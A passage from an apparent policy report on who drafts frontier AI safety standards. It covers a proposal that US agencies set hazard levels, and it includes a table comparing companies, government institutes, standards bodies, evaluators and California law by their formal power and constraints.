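A more ambitious proposal would have public agencies, rather than companies, write the first draft of both the risk list and the pass criteria. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each level, following the way the government already classifies nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. The list would still be short, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and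 loss of control. The deadline also looks optimistic, since NIST had not produced a draft of one voluntary testing framework more than a year after outlining it. Agencies working that quickly would have good reason to borrow the thresholds that companies have already written.

### The drafters compared

The table lists the main drafters as of December 2026. "Later control" means the power to decide what happens to the text after others have commented.

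| Drafter | Text | Formal power | Later control | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Safety frameworks; internal standards under the White House Accord | SB 53 binds large developers to their own frameworks | Nearly complete | Publicity, and the threat of stricter law |
| Frontier Model Forum | Definitions and test methods | None | Complete over its own texts | Its members' shared interests |
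| NIST's zero-draft team | Drafts on testing and documentation | None until a standards body adopts them | That of an ordinary contributor | Avoids prescribing methods |
| CAISSI | Guidance on misuse, benchmarks and uplift | Advice, unless a law refers to it | Complete | Changing political direction |
| UK AISI | Best practice for frontier developers | None | Shared with developers | No right of access to models |
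| Network of government institutes | Joint guidance on evaluation | None | Shared among ten members | Has to avoid what members dispute |
| SC 42 (ISO and IEC) | International AI standards | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to them | Strong, through its working groups | Consensus and slow procedures |
| JTC 21 (CEN and CENELEC) | Harmonised standards for the AI Act | Presumption of compliance once the Commission cites them | Strong, through its working groups | The Commission's request and deadlines |
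| The EU Code's chairs | Code of Practice for general-purpose models | A recognised way to comply with the AI Act | Strong while drafting, little since | The Act's definition of systemic risk |
| Independent evaluators | Protocols, templates and reviews | None | Complete over their own texts | Developers' permission, and funding |
| California | Risk list in SB 53; incident reporting | Law | Legislature amends; state offices advise and run reporting | Leaves thresholds to companies |
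| A future Commerce Department regulator | Evaluation rules | Could block releases if a bill passes | Would depend on the bill | Doesn't exist yet |
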